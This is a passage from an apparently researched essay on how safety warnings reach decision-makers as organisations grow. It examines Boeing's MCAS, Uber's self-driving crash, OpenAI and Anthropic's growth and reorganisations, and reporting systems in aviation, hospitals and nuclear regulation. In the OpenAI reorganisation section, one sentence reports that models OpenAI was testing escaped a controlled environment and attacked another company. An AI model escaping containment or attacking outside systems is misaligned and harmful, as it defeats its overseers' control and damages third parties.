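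The committee noted that not all of the representatives' omissions broke FAA rules. Representatives had to check compliance but were not required to pass on every serious doubt. A second route for raising concerns is much weaker if the people who relay them can choose not to and depend on the company for their careers.

Boeing denied keeping the redesign from the FAA. It said it had told regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed it during test flights. Yet an international review team found that Boeing had not updated certification plans and some safety documents to describe the change. Information about MCAS had also gone to separate groups within the FAA, so some officials may have known about the new version while others made decisions based on the old one.

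A representative who did go to the FAA might have met the same obstacles there. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from February 2020, 49 per cent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as a reason people did not report them.

### No single meeting

The evening before Challenger's launch, the engineers and the managers who disagreed with them at least argued about the danger on one call. The concerns about the MAX came up over six years, in emails, test reports and small meetings in different parts of Boeing. Most of the emails about MCAS asked a question and did not ask anyone to hold back the plane. By the summer of 2016, the most important facts were spread out like this:

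| Fact | Who knew | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| A slow reaction to MCAS could be catastrophic | Some engineers, test pilots and FAA representatives at Boeing | Teal, Leverkuhn and apparently the FAA |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Engineers working on it | Teal, when he approved the redesign |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | Engineers and test pilots | Teal, when he approved the redesign |
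| MCAS had become more powerful | Teal and Leverkuhn | The FAA official who allowed its removal from the manual |

Each fact looked manageable by itself. Relying on one sensor matters less if pilots can quickly correct a false activation, and a slow pilot response matters less if false activations are very rare or MCAS moves the stabiliser only slightly. People who answered one question could reasonably assume that the rest of the system was sound. The danger came from the combination, which nobody was responsible for assessing.

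A rule that every objection to a launch must reach the top would have done little to prevent this kind of loss, because most of the engineers had not objected to anything. Boeing would have needed someone to keep a list of open questions about MCAS and review it whenever the design changed. The March 2016 meeting where managers approved the redesign was an obvious time to do so. A one-page list with the ten-second result and the question about the single sensor would have alerted Teal to two of the three things he later said he had not known.

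A list short enough for a chief engineer to read would probably have to cover only systems that can move the controls by themselves, or failures rated hazardous or worse.

### What employees thought of the new reporting system

After the crashes, Boeing created a board committee on safety and began a company-wide expansion of its *safety management system*, a set of routines for finding and controlling risks. It also introduced a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019 and reorganised the management of the employees who act for the FAA. Congress ordered a review by an outside panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The panel published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

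The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had detailed policies and training, but many employees did not know the purpose of the safety programme or their part in it. Employees in all kinds of jobs also doubted that the programme would last. Boeing could report how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

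The FAA panel could not identify a clear and consistent channel for reporting safety concerns. Employees did not understand which of several systems to use or when, and they doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous. Most preferred to tell their manager, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded these concerns or that anyone resolved them systematically. Employees who filed a report did not always learn the outcome, and a manager could end up investigating a report from their own part of the hierarchy.

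Adding a channel had therefore not given employees a second route they trusted. The number of Speak Up reports is also a poor measure of how freely people raise concerns. It could rise because of greater trust or worse problems in the factory, and it leaves out anything employees told only their managers.

The reorganisation had left fewer opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against the thousand or so employees now acting for the FAA. But managers could still affect these employees' pay and their place in the order for layoffs, and some employees described changes in how their bosses treated them or new assignments they had not asked for. The panel also found engineers who had a new supervisor on paper but in practice still reported to the old one. Boeing did not supply the figures the panel requested on whether the measures to protect these employees worked.

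Executives had only a small direct financial incentive to care about product safety, which accounted for about 4 per cent of their annual bonus for 2022. Boeing may have changed this the following year. The panel relied mainly on interviews, so it could describe confusion and fear but not estimate how many serious concerns had been lost.

Boeing said it would review the panel's assessment and learn from it, according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, urged "all teammates to use their voices to speak up". This may help people who are unsure whether the company wants to hear from them, but many employees were already speaking to their managers, and Boeing could not show what happened to their concerns.

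### The door plug

The panel had been working for ten months when, on 5 January 2024, a door plug, which fills an exit the airline does not need, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) points out that the review predated the accident, so the panel had not set out to explain it. Its members wrote, however, that serious quality problems that became public during their work had increased their concern.

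The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Renton had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets, and nobody had made the required record. Without that record, inspectors had no prompt to check the bolts. A missing record can thus prevent a warning because nobody knows there is a problem to report. In 2025 the board concluded that Boeing had not given its factory workers enough training, guidance and oversight to consistently follow the procedure for removing parts.

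Pierson had written about this factory in 2018. The accident makes his worries about production look more reasonable, but it does not show that a pause that year would have prevented a mistake five years later.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), Boeing and the agency were working on them and the FAA was tracking each one. The panel had asked Boeing to make investigations more independent, to tell people what happened to their reports, and to explain more clearly how Speak Up protects their identity. It also asked Boeing to record and follow up every safety concern that an employee mentions informally to a manager. That last change may matter most, because it would cover the way employees already prefer to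 raise concerns. It would also let Boeing count the concerns its managers receive and how many they answer.

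## What does rapid growth do to the route a warning takes?

NASA and Boeing were already large when the warnings about the O-rings and MCAS failed to get through. In a company that multiplies its headcount within a few years, the route upward also changes while warnings are travelling along it. Each warning passes through more managers, many of them new to managing, and the director who promised to look into a concern may have a different job a month later.

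AI companies are an extreme case. In late 2023, The Information reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had grown from 85 to 300 employees since the start of the year, and that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had grown from 375 in February to 770. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

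OpenAI's current size is less certain. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* adds that reaching this by the end of the year would take about 12 hires a day. The Information's organisation chart, Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, still listed roughly 4,500 people in July, but that figure may be old. By August, OpenAI expected to have more than 8,000 by the end of the year (Forlini, 2026, *When OpenAI employees have a problem, they email this special address*).

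### More levels or bigger teams

Suppose every manager has eight direct reports. Three levels below the chief executive can then hold 584 people (8 + 64 + 512), and four can hold 4,680. A company of 300 needs three levels, so an engineer at the bottom has two managers between them and the chief executive. A company of 5,300 needs five levels, so an engineer at the bottom has four managers in between. If each manager passes on 70 per cent of concerns, the share of the engineer's concerns that reaches the chief executive falls from 49 to 24 per cent as the company grows.

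That is the worst case, since only about 600 of the 5,300 would be on the fifth level and most of the others would have three managers above them. If managers averaged 8.3 reports instead of eight, the company wouldn't need a fifth level at all. Real companies are also uneven, and Anthropic's hierarchy may be flatter or deeper. But growth on this scale adds at least one level unless managers take on more people.

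How many more depends on how short the company wants the route to be. The last column of this table assumes that a manager spends ten hours a week on direct reports:

| Reports per manager | Managers between the lowest level and the chief executive | Managers needed for 5,300 people | Time per report each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | about 660 | 75 minutes |
| 12 | 3 | about 440 | 50 minutes |
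| 18 | 2 | about 295 | 33 minutes |

To keep the route as short as it was at 300 people, each manager would need 18 direct reports, and each of them would get less than half as much of the manager's time. A manager with 33 minutes a week for the engineer with the stop-button problem will probably spend them on the launch. The manager will have less time to rerun a test or learn which engineers worry about everything and which almost never complain. The manager will also hear more concerns, and so have more reason to shorten each one.

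The shorter route can still deliver more concerns. If four attentive managers in sequence each pass on 70 per cent of the concerns they receive, two overloaded managers deliver just as many by each passing on 49 per cent, and more if they exceed that rate. The calculation leaves out concerns that nobody mentions because the manager never had time to ask.

### New managers and new colleagues

If each manager has eight direct reports, a company of 300 needs fewer than 40 managers and a company of 5,300 needs about 660. Even if all of the original 300 had stayed and become managers, more than half of the managers would be later hires. Some of these would have managed elsewhere, but many would be managing for the first time, and almost all would be new to the company's executives. To amplify a concern, a manager has to know which vice president will read a long email and which one needs a phone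 call, and that takes time to learn.

Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024, described the experience in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) on his website, calv.info. The company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in that time, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70 per cent of his colleagues. He wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including reporting structures and how the company communicates. Nearly everyone in leadership had a drastically different job from two or three years before. OpenAI had mostly promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, and many very competent leaders were not much good at presentations or office politics. French-Owen meant this as praise, and promoting people this way probably does lead to better products. But getting an unwelcome test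 result past a director takes some of the presentation and political skills that OpenAI was not selecting for.

Newcomers have a more basic problem, which is knowing whom to tell. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82 per cent of its staff in September 2026 had been there for less than 21 months. A new engineer can find the official reporting line in a handbook, but it is harder to find out who can order a stop, whether somebody has already reported the same failure, or what the company has promised customers about it. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. Staff who don't know who is responsible for a safeguard won't know whom to tell when it fails.

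Growth also makes it harder to know what other teams are doing. In teams of eight, 300 people form about 37 teams and 5,300 form about 660, so the number of possible pairs of teams rises from under 700 to more than 200,000. Most pairs have nothing to discuss, but a few do, and nobody has a list of them. French-Owen saw three or four separate prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the company decided to launch one. Duplicate prototypes waste some effort, but it is more dangerous when one team knows that a control sometimes fails and another, unaware of this, is about to rely on it, as happened with MCAS.

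### When the recipient changes jobs

Suppose the director in the stop-button example has promised the engineer an answer by Friday, and on Thursday the company moves the director to another division. The replacement inherits a budget, a launch date and a summary with a green row. The director made the promise in conversation, so it is lost even though nobody rejected the concern. The engineer then has to explain the concern again to a stranger, or may assume that the new director already knows about it.

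OpenAI reorganised nearly six times in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), or nearly five, according to 龙玥's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*. Both are Chinese summaries of the same August Financial Times report, and both say the upheaval had frustrated some staff. OpenAI responded that it operates at an unusual pace and isn't afraid to reorganise.

Several of the changes affected people to whom an employee might have taken a safety concern:

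- In February OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, gave the members other roles and made the team's leader "chief futurist", as Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported.
- In April the executive in charge of deployment, Fidji Simo, went on medical leave, and other executives took over parts of the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).
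- In July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.
- By mid-August the chief futurist and the head of ethics had gone too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described "a spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams.

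The most disputed change concerns the preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to prevent it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber security. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* notes that the team was disbanded soon after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

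OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the company has research leaders for each subject, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, the company says there was a single change of leadership. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report, but nobody disputes that different people are now responsible for different risks.

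Accounts also differ on OpenAI's reasons. Engadget and TNW connect the change with a "streamlining" before the company's stock market listing, whereas 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI gave this explanation for executives' departures. 龙玥 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said technical progress required stronger safeguards and the company had integrated research, safety and security more deeply into model development.

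There is a reasonable case for such integration. TNW notes that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may notice more. In early August, soon after the reported change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so somebody there could still slow development. The new arrangement seems weakest for a danger that involves two subjects, such as a model that could break into a laboratory's computers and also has the expertise to use the equipment. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain is the first person who would see both parts of that concern, so recognising it depends heavily on one person's attention.

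Whatever the merits of each change, the turnover is hard on anyone with an unresolved concern. An employee might have taken one to the head of mission alignment in January, the head of preparedness in March and the head of safety in June. By mid-August, the first and third had left the company and the second had moved to other research. Titles could also mislead employees about who could still get something done. 龙玥 describes a pattern in which OpenAI moved executives into new or vaguely defined posts some time before they left. Simo became a part-time adviser in July, but two people close to the company told the Financial Times that Simo still talked to staff almost every day. OpenAI said Simo was carrying out the advisory role as planned.

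### Reaching the founders

In a small company, an employee can skip the hierarchy by talking to a founder in the kitchen. A founder who has ten half-hour conversations with staff each week can see everyone in a company of 300 about every seven months. With 5,300 employees, seeing everyone once would take ten years. In practice the founder will stop trying and talk mostly to senior executives, who may themselves get too little time with the founder. One insider quoted in the Financial Times report described OpenAI's executives as competing for the attention of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

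Written chat helps founders stay in contact with more people as a company grows. French-Owen found OpenAI's leaders "quite visible" at 3,000 people because they regularly joined discussions on Slack, the messaging system where nearly all of the company's work took place. An engineer could get an executive's attention there without an appointment. But many colleagues can read a Slack channel, including the engineer's own manager, so people who believe they shouldn't embarrass the boss will hesitate to post there. French-Owen also described the company as secretive, with several Slack workspaces that each had different permissions, so the people who would understand a warning may not be able to see it.

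OpenAI has also given employees a formal route to its founders. Employees can write to an address that begins with "friction@" to report anything that slows them down. According to Forlini, the leadership team sorts the emails and picks those it considers worthwhile, and Altman or Brockman steps in if one seems important enough. The address existed for some time before it caught on in late 2025, when Simo had a vice president, Irina Kofman, monitor the inbox and started a monthly company-wide update on what had been fixed. Simo has since stepped down, but the process and the updates continue.

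This design has much of what research on silence recommends. Anyone can use it, a named person reads the messages, and employees can see that some complaints have results. A former employee told Forlini, "literally anybody can complain about big company bullsh*t directly to Sam". This skip-level channel also still works after tenfold growth, but only because someone selects the messages first. If each of 8,000 employees wrote once a year, about 30 emails would arrive every working day.

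Forlini's examples, however, are parking spaces, vending machines for IT equipment and credits for using OpenAI's models. None is a safety concern, and the channel might work against people who raise one. A former team leader who had received "dozens" of friction emails said that once Altman and Brockman back a complaint, whoever is responsible for the block is more or less told to "shut up and do it". A team that wants to launch on Tuesday would see an engineer who insists on another thousand stop tests as a block. Forlini reports no case of someone using the address to override a safety check, and executives may well recognise a complaint that tries to. But a channel for removing delays needs some rule about those that exist for a reason, such as safety checks.

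### Less time for every hop

Fast-growing organisations usually have fast competitors. French-Owen helped build Codex in seven weeks, from the first line of code to the public launch, with a team of about 17. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and on the last night five people stayed up until four in the morning to get the software running. He remembers it as a highlight of his career and does not mention anyone ignoring a danger. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days.

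Each extra layer of management matters more when schedules are short. Suppose each manager takes three working days to read a concern, ask a question and pass it on. A warning raised two weeks before a launch reaches the top with four working days to spare if it goes through two managers, but two working days after the launch if it goes through four. In the second case, the company releases the product without a decision on the concern, even though every manager passed it on in full.

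### Uber's self-driving cars

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email about the dangers of its test cars. Five days later one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The email went directly to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers, according to Packt. Efrati made it public that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) adds that Efrati's publication, The Information, checked the claims with current and former employees.

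Miller had already written a report and urged colleagues to investigate after one of the cars nearly caused a crash in November 2017. By his account, they told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time". NASA came to regard burned O-rings in much the same way, but the Uber unit was only a few years old.

Miller wrote in his March email that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February, as Fortune (2018) quotes it, and that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". Backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive, and Uber had been slow to investigate several accidents, including one in which a car drove on the pavement. Miller thought that some of the drivers were poorly trained and that Uber kept people on after repeated mistakes. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one, and Leftlane News'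 *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he asked for the second person back.

The accident fits parts of this warning closely. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it, and had designed its own system to leave emergencies to the driver. The driver was looking down towards a mobile phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

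The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with the way people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also blamed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan at the time, and the NTSB found that the unit lacked people with a background in managing safety.

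Here the concern reached people with authority, in detail and with a proposed solution, and Uber was still testing on public roads five days later. Five days is a short time to retrain or hire drivers, but an executive could have suspended testing in an afternoon. Miller's report in November was probably the better opportunity, since four months were left. We also don't know how readers took the email. According to Gizmodo Australia, Miller sent it just before leaving for another job, which may have freed him to be blunt but could also have made it easier to dismiss as a departing employee's complaint.

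Extra layers of management therefore don't explain this case. A better explanation is that the unit expanded its operations before it had adequate safeguards. It had put cars on public roads, and halved the number of people watching them, before it had a safety division that could have taken responsibility for Miller's concern, so only the people responsible for making the cars work could act on the email. Business Insider later quoted insiders who blamed the disabled braking on chaos inside the organisation.

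Uber changed its organisation, technology and procedures after the crash, and the NTSB credited some of the changes with reducing the risk. Two years later, another manager in the unit still sent a 1,500-word email directly to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The email, which Efrati also reported, said that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us". It was mainly about the unit's lack of progress. The manager may have written to Khosrowshahi out of trust in that route or after giving up on the normal one.

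### What a larger company can do better

Uber's lack of a safety division is also the best argument that growth can help. A company of 300 may have nobody whose main job is to receive concerns, whereas one of 5,300 can pay for investigators, lawyers and test engineers who don't work for the product team. French-Owen thought OpenAI had more people working on safety than its critics assumed, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm. When he arrived and asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one, but there was by the time he wrote about the company. A plan like that gives employees a deadline for raising objections.

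Growth can also protect the person who speaks up, because an anonymous report about the stop test is harder to trace when twenty engineers run the test. But if all twenty know about the same failure, each may leave reporting it to the others. New colleagues are also not yet used to the failures that everyone else treats as routine.

In a small company, a warning usually takes a short route that ends with a founder, and if the founder disagrees, there may be nobody else to ask. Larger companies tend to acquire boards and outside investors, but this doesn't always reduce the founders' power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an independent trust that can generally choose a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders that would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters after the listing. NASA and Boeing had plenty of specialists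 and formal reviews, so these can't be enough by themselves.

There is little direct evidence about the effect of growth. French-Owen's essay covers one person's year at one company, and the Financial Times relied largely on unnamed insiders. Neither counted how many concerns reached executives before and after a period of hiring. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because companies that grow fivefold in two years usually also have a successful product, close rivals and a lot of money at stake. Any of these could make managers less willing to hear bad news, even in a company that had stopped hiring.

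## Which ways of carrying warnings upward have worked in other fields?

Pilots, nurses, nuclear inspectors and car workers all have formal ways of raising a concern that don't depend on one manager's goodwill. Some of these systems have run for decades, long enough to examine whether they prevent accidents or only produce more reports. They also address different failures, and a system that gets more people to speak up may do nothing to stop managers overruling them.

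### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

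The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over with FAA funding and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA an account of what went wrong, with their contact details on a separate strip. At least two experienced analysts read it, and they may ring the sender with questions. They then return the strip as a receipt, remove anything that could identify the people involved, and add reports to a public database. If a danger looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

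Reporting also protects pilots from some penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine pilots or suspend their licences as long as they reported it within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and not involved a crime or an accident. Pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years don't qualify.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a sender's identity. The system evidently encourages people to report concerns they would otherwise keep to themselves. The sender's managers also can't filter the reports, because they go straight to an outside body. But NASA can only send alerts, so an airline or regulator that disagrees with one can still decline to act on it.

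It is much harder to show that ASRS has prevented accidents. American air travel has become far safer since 1976, but training, aircraft and radar have also improved, and the FAA responded to the TWA crash by requiring airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. NASA cautions against using the number of reports about a problem to estimate how common it is, because people choose what to report.

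### Guardians in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) put its confidential route inside each organisation. In 2015 Robert Francis, the barrister who had led an inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital, published a review called *Freedom to Speak Up*. He found many staff were still afraid to report problems, and recommended that every NHS organisation appoint someone to help them. Hospitals began appointing these "Freedom to Speak Up Guardians" the following year.

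A nurse who doesn't want to go to a manager, or has already tried, can take a concern to the guardian. They agree on how much the guardian may reveal about the nurse's identity. The guardian then finds someone with the authority to act, going to the chief executive if necessary, and later tells the nurse what happened. Guardians don't normally investigate concerns themselves, and they can't order a ward to close.

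Guardians handled about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24, according to the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported them. Only about a fifth of the 2023–24 cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, and many of the others were about colleagues' behaviour. But staff did not become noticeably more confident about speaking up. In the NHS staff survey, about 62 per cent felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them in both 2021 and 2023.

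As with Boeing's Speak Up system, the rise in cases could reflect greater trust or worse conditions, and we can't tell from these figures whether patients came to less harm. Hospitals also put very different amounts of effort into the role. Aled Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians for a study published in 2022 and found that some had little or no time set aside for the work.

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended closing the National Guardian's Office as part of a wider cut in the number of patient safety bodies, and the government accepted the recommendation. Hospitals were to keep their own guardians, but those guardians are hospital employees, and the decision removed the independent national body that could support a guardian in conflict with a chief executive.

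### What hotline numbers can show

Most large companies have a hotline for reporting misconduct. The best available evidence suggests that a rise in the number of reports is not a sign that the company is in trouble, though an executive may read it that way. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through systems run by NAVEX, and compared the number of reports with what happened to each company later.

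Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly heavy user, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and a 20.4 per cent lower settlement total.

A plausible explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble for other reasons, and Stubben and Welch could not assign hotlines at random to rule this out. They also measured lawsuits and fines, not accidents. Most hotline reports concern issues such as harassment, fraud and conflicts of interest, so the result may not apply to an engineer's doubts about a test.

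A hotline that receives very few reports looks suspicious. In NAVEX's figures for 2025, the median was 1.65 reports per 100 employees, up from 1.57 the year before. A company of 1,000 people that received three reports all year would be at less than a fifth of the median. Its executives should find out whether employees know about the hotline and trust it before concluding that the company has few problems.

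### Teaching people to speak up

A hotline helps only if people decide to use it, and hospitals have tried to encourage staff to do so through training. Trainers often teach a set routine, such as stating a concern twice and then calling for help if the other person doesn't respond.

Training people to speak up does not always work. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, actors playing colleagues gave them several reasons to object. Those who had already taken the workshop were no more likely to speak up effectively. These experienced doctors presumably knew that they should object to a dangerous decision, so something other than a lack of instruction may have held them back.

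Changing the boss's behaviour had a much larger effect in another experiment. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, had 55 medical students assist at a simulated operation. With a few sentences, the surgeon encouraged some of them to voice their opinions and discouraged the others, then made a deliberate mistake in the same session. Among the encouraged students, 82 per cent spoke up, compared with 30 per cent of the discouraged students. The experiment doesn't show how much encouragement adds to a surgeon's ordinary behaviour, because the comparison group was actively discouraged.

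Neither experiment involved real patients. The most useful evidence on deaths comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which trained surgical teams to hold briefings, use checklists and challenge each other. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had taken part in the training with 34 that had not yet done so. The annual death rate after surgery fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others.

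This is better evidence than a count of reports, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned and the two groups differed from the start. The programme also changed several things at once, so the checklists may have saved more lives than the training in speaking up. Still, a briefing before each operation makes it easier for a nurse to speak up, because someone asks for concerns.

### Written dissent at the nuclear regulator

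Training won't help someone who has already argued an objection and lost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two procedures for employees in that position, one for before a decision and one for after it.

Many of the agency's documents need the agreement of several specialists before a manager signs them. Under the *non-concurrence* procedure, a specialist who disagrees can refuse to endorse the document and explain why in writing. The people responsible for it must answer in writing, and the manager who signs it sees both the objection and the answer. This directly counters filtering because the objection reaches the decision-maker in the specialist's own words.

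If the agency has already taken a position, an employee can file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel of three, including one member chosen from a list the employee proposes, reviews it. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and explains the decision to the employee. The employee can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that nearby earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. A panel disagreed with him, and in 2014 the agency rejected his appeal. No such earthquake has happened since. Peck got a review by people outside his chain of command and a written answer that outsiders could examine, which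 is more than Thiokol's engineers got in 1986.

But managers still make the decision. The procedures guarantee employees a hearing but don't give a second body the power to say no. They also require employees to put their names to a disagreement with their superiors, so they don't help those who are afraid to do that. Some disagreements also continue outside the procedures. In 2016, seven of the agency's engineers, acting as private citizens, used a petition process meant for the public to demand faster action on an electrical weakness in nuclear plants. The agency had known about the problem for four years and was already working on it with the industry.

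### NASA's second chain of command

After the loss of Columbia, NASA tried to give technical objections more force. The accident board had recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The board wanted the authority to be funded directly by headquarters and to have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain how technical authority developed at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. NASA first planned a system of specially appointed experts, modelled on the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It later adopted a system closer to Goddard's existing one, with separate lines of authority for project management, engineering and safety. Besides engineering and safety, there is a third kind of technical authority for health and medicine.

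A lead engineer on a Goddard project works with the project manager every day but answers to the engineering organisation on technical matters. That reporting line runs up through several levels of engineering managers to the head of the centre, then to NASA's chief engineer and finally to the Administrator, who runs the agency. Under the governance policy that NASA (2023) adopted the year before Starliner's crewed flight, the technical authorities have their own funding and must formally agree before anyone accepts a risk to safety or mission success. If lives are at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their representatives, must also agree.

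This is stronger than a right to be heard, because a project manager can't simply overrule the engineer. But both reporting lines still end with the Administrator, who can decide to launch despite the engineer's objection.

Any employee who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can also file a *formal dissent*. As Hyde and colleagues describe it, the employee notifies the relevant technical authority, and the two sides write down what they disagree about and how each sees the risks. A manager then decides. If the employee still disagrees, the dissent can go up level by level to the Administrator. The technical authority guides the employee through the process and makes sure the right data are available. An older slide deck, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, adds that the employee receives a written decision, which becomes part of the project's record.

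Technical authorities are also supposed to look for people who may disagree, before anyone files a dissent, and help resolve the matter. They could therefore pass on concerns that might otherwise go unheard, since an engineer who would never write to the Administrator may well answer a senior colleague who asks.

The formal process is less suited to early or uncertain warnings, because it applies after a decision has been made and calls for an argument well supported by data. Boisjoly could not have quantified his concern the night before Challenger's launch. People also seem reluctant to use the process. Hyde and colleagues call disputes that drag on without resolution "churn". In the most common kind they describe, a programme has accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody has filed a dissent. They see filing as a way to end such disputes, but an engineer who hears colleagues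 call a persistent objection "churn" may decide to drop it.

### What happened on Starliner

On 5 June 2024 two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, took off for the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and mission control recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts could safely come home in the same capsule.

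Senior officials had the shuttle accidents in mind. *Whither Starliner?* (The Space Review, 2024) recounts that Russ DeLoach, NASA's head of safety, told reporters that August he was "hyper-focused" on "combating organizational silence". On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, although Boeing had said it was confident in the capsule. It landed safely in September, but another thruster, of a different type, failed on the way down. The investigators later reported that if one more had failed, anyone on board would have died.

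NASA's decision looks like a success for the reforms. In 1986 NASA pressed a contractor's engineers for proof when they wanted to stop, but in 2024 it refused to take the risk even though its contractor was confident. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that advises NASA and Congress, praised the decision in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) as the product of a strong safety culture. Panel members had watched some of the key meetings.

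A year later NASA published a 312-page investigation based partly on 66 interviews with people from line engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) and SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quote its findings at length, and they are hard to square with what officials and the panel had said earlier:

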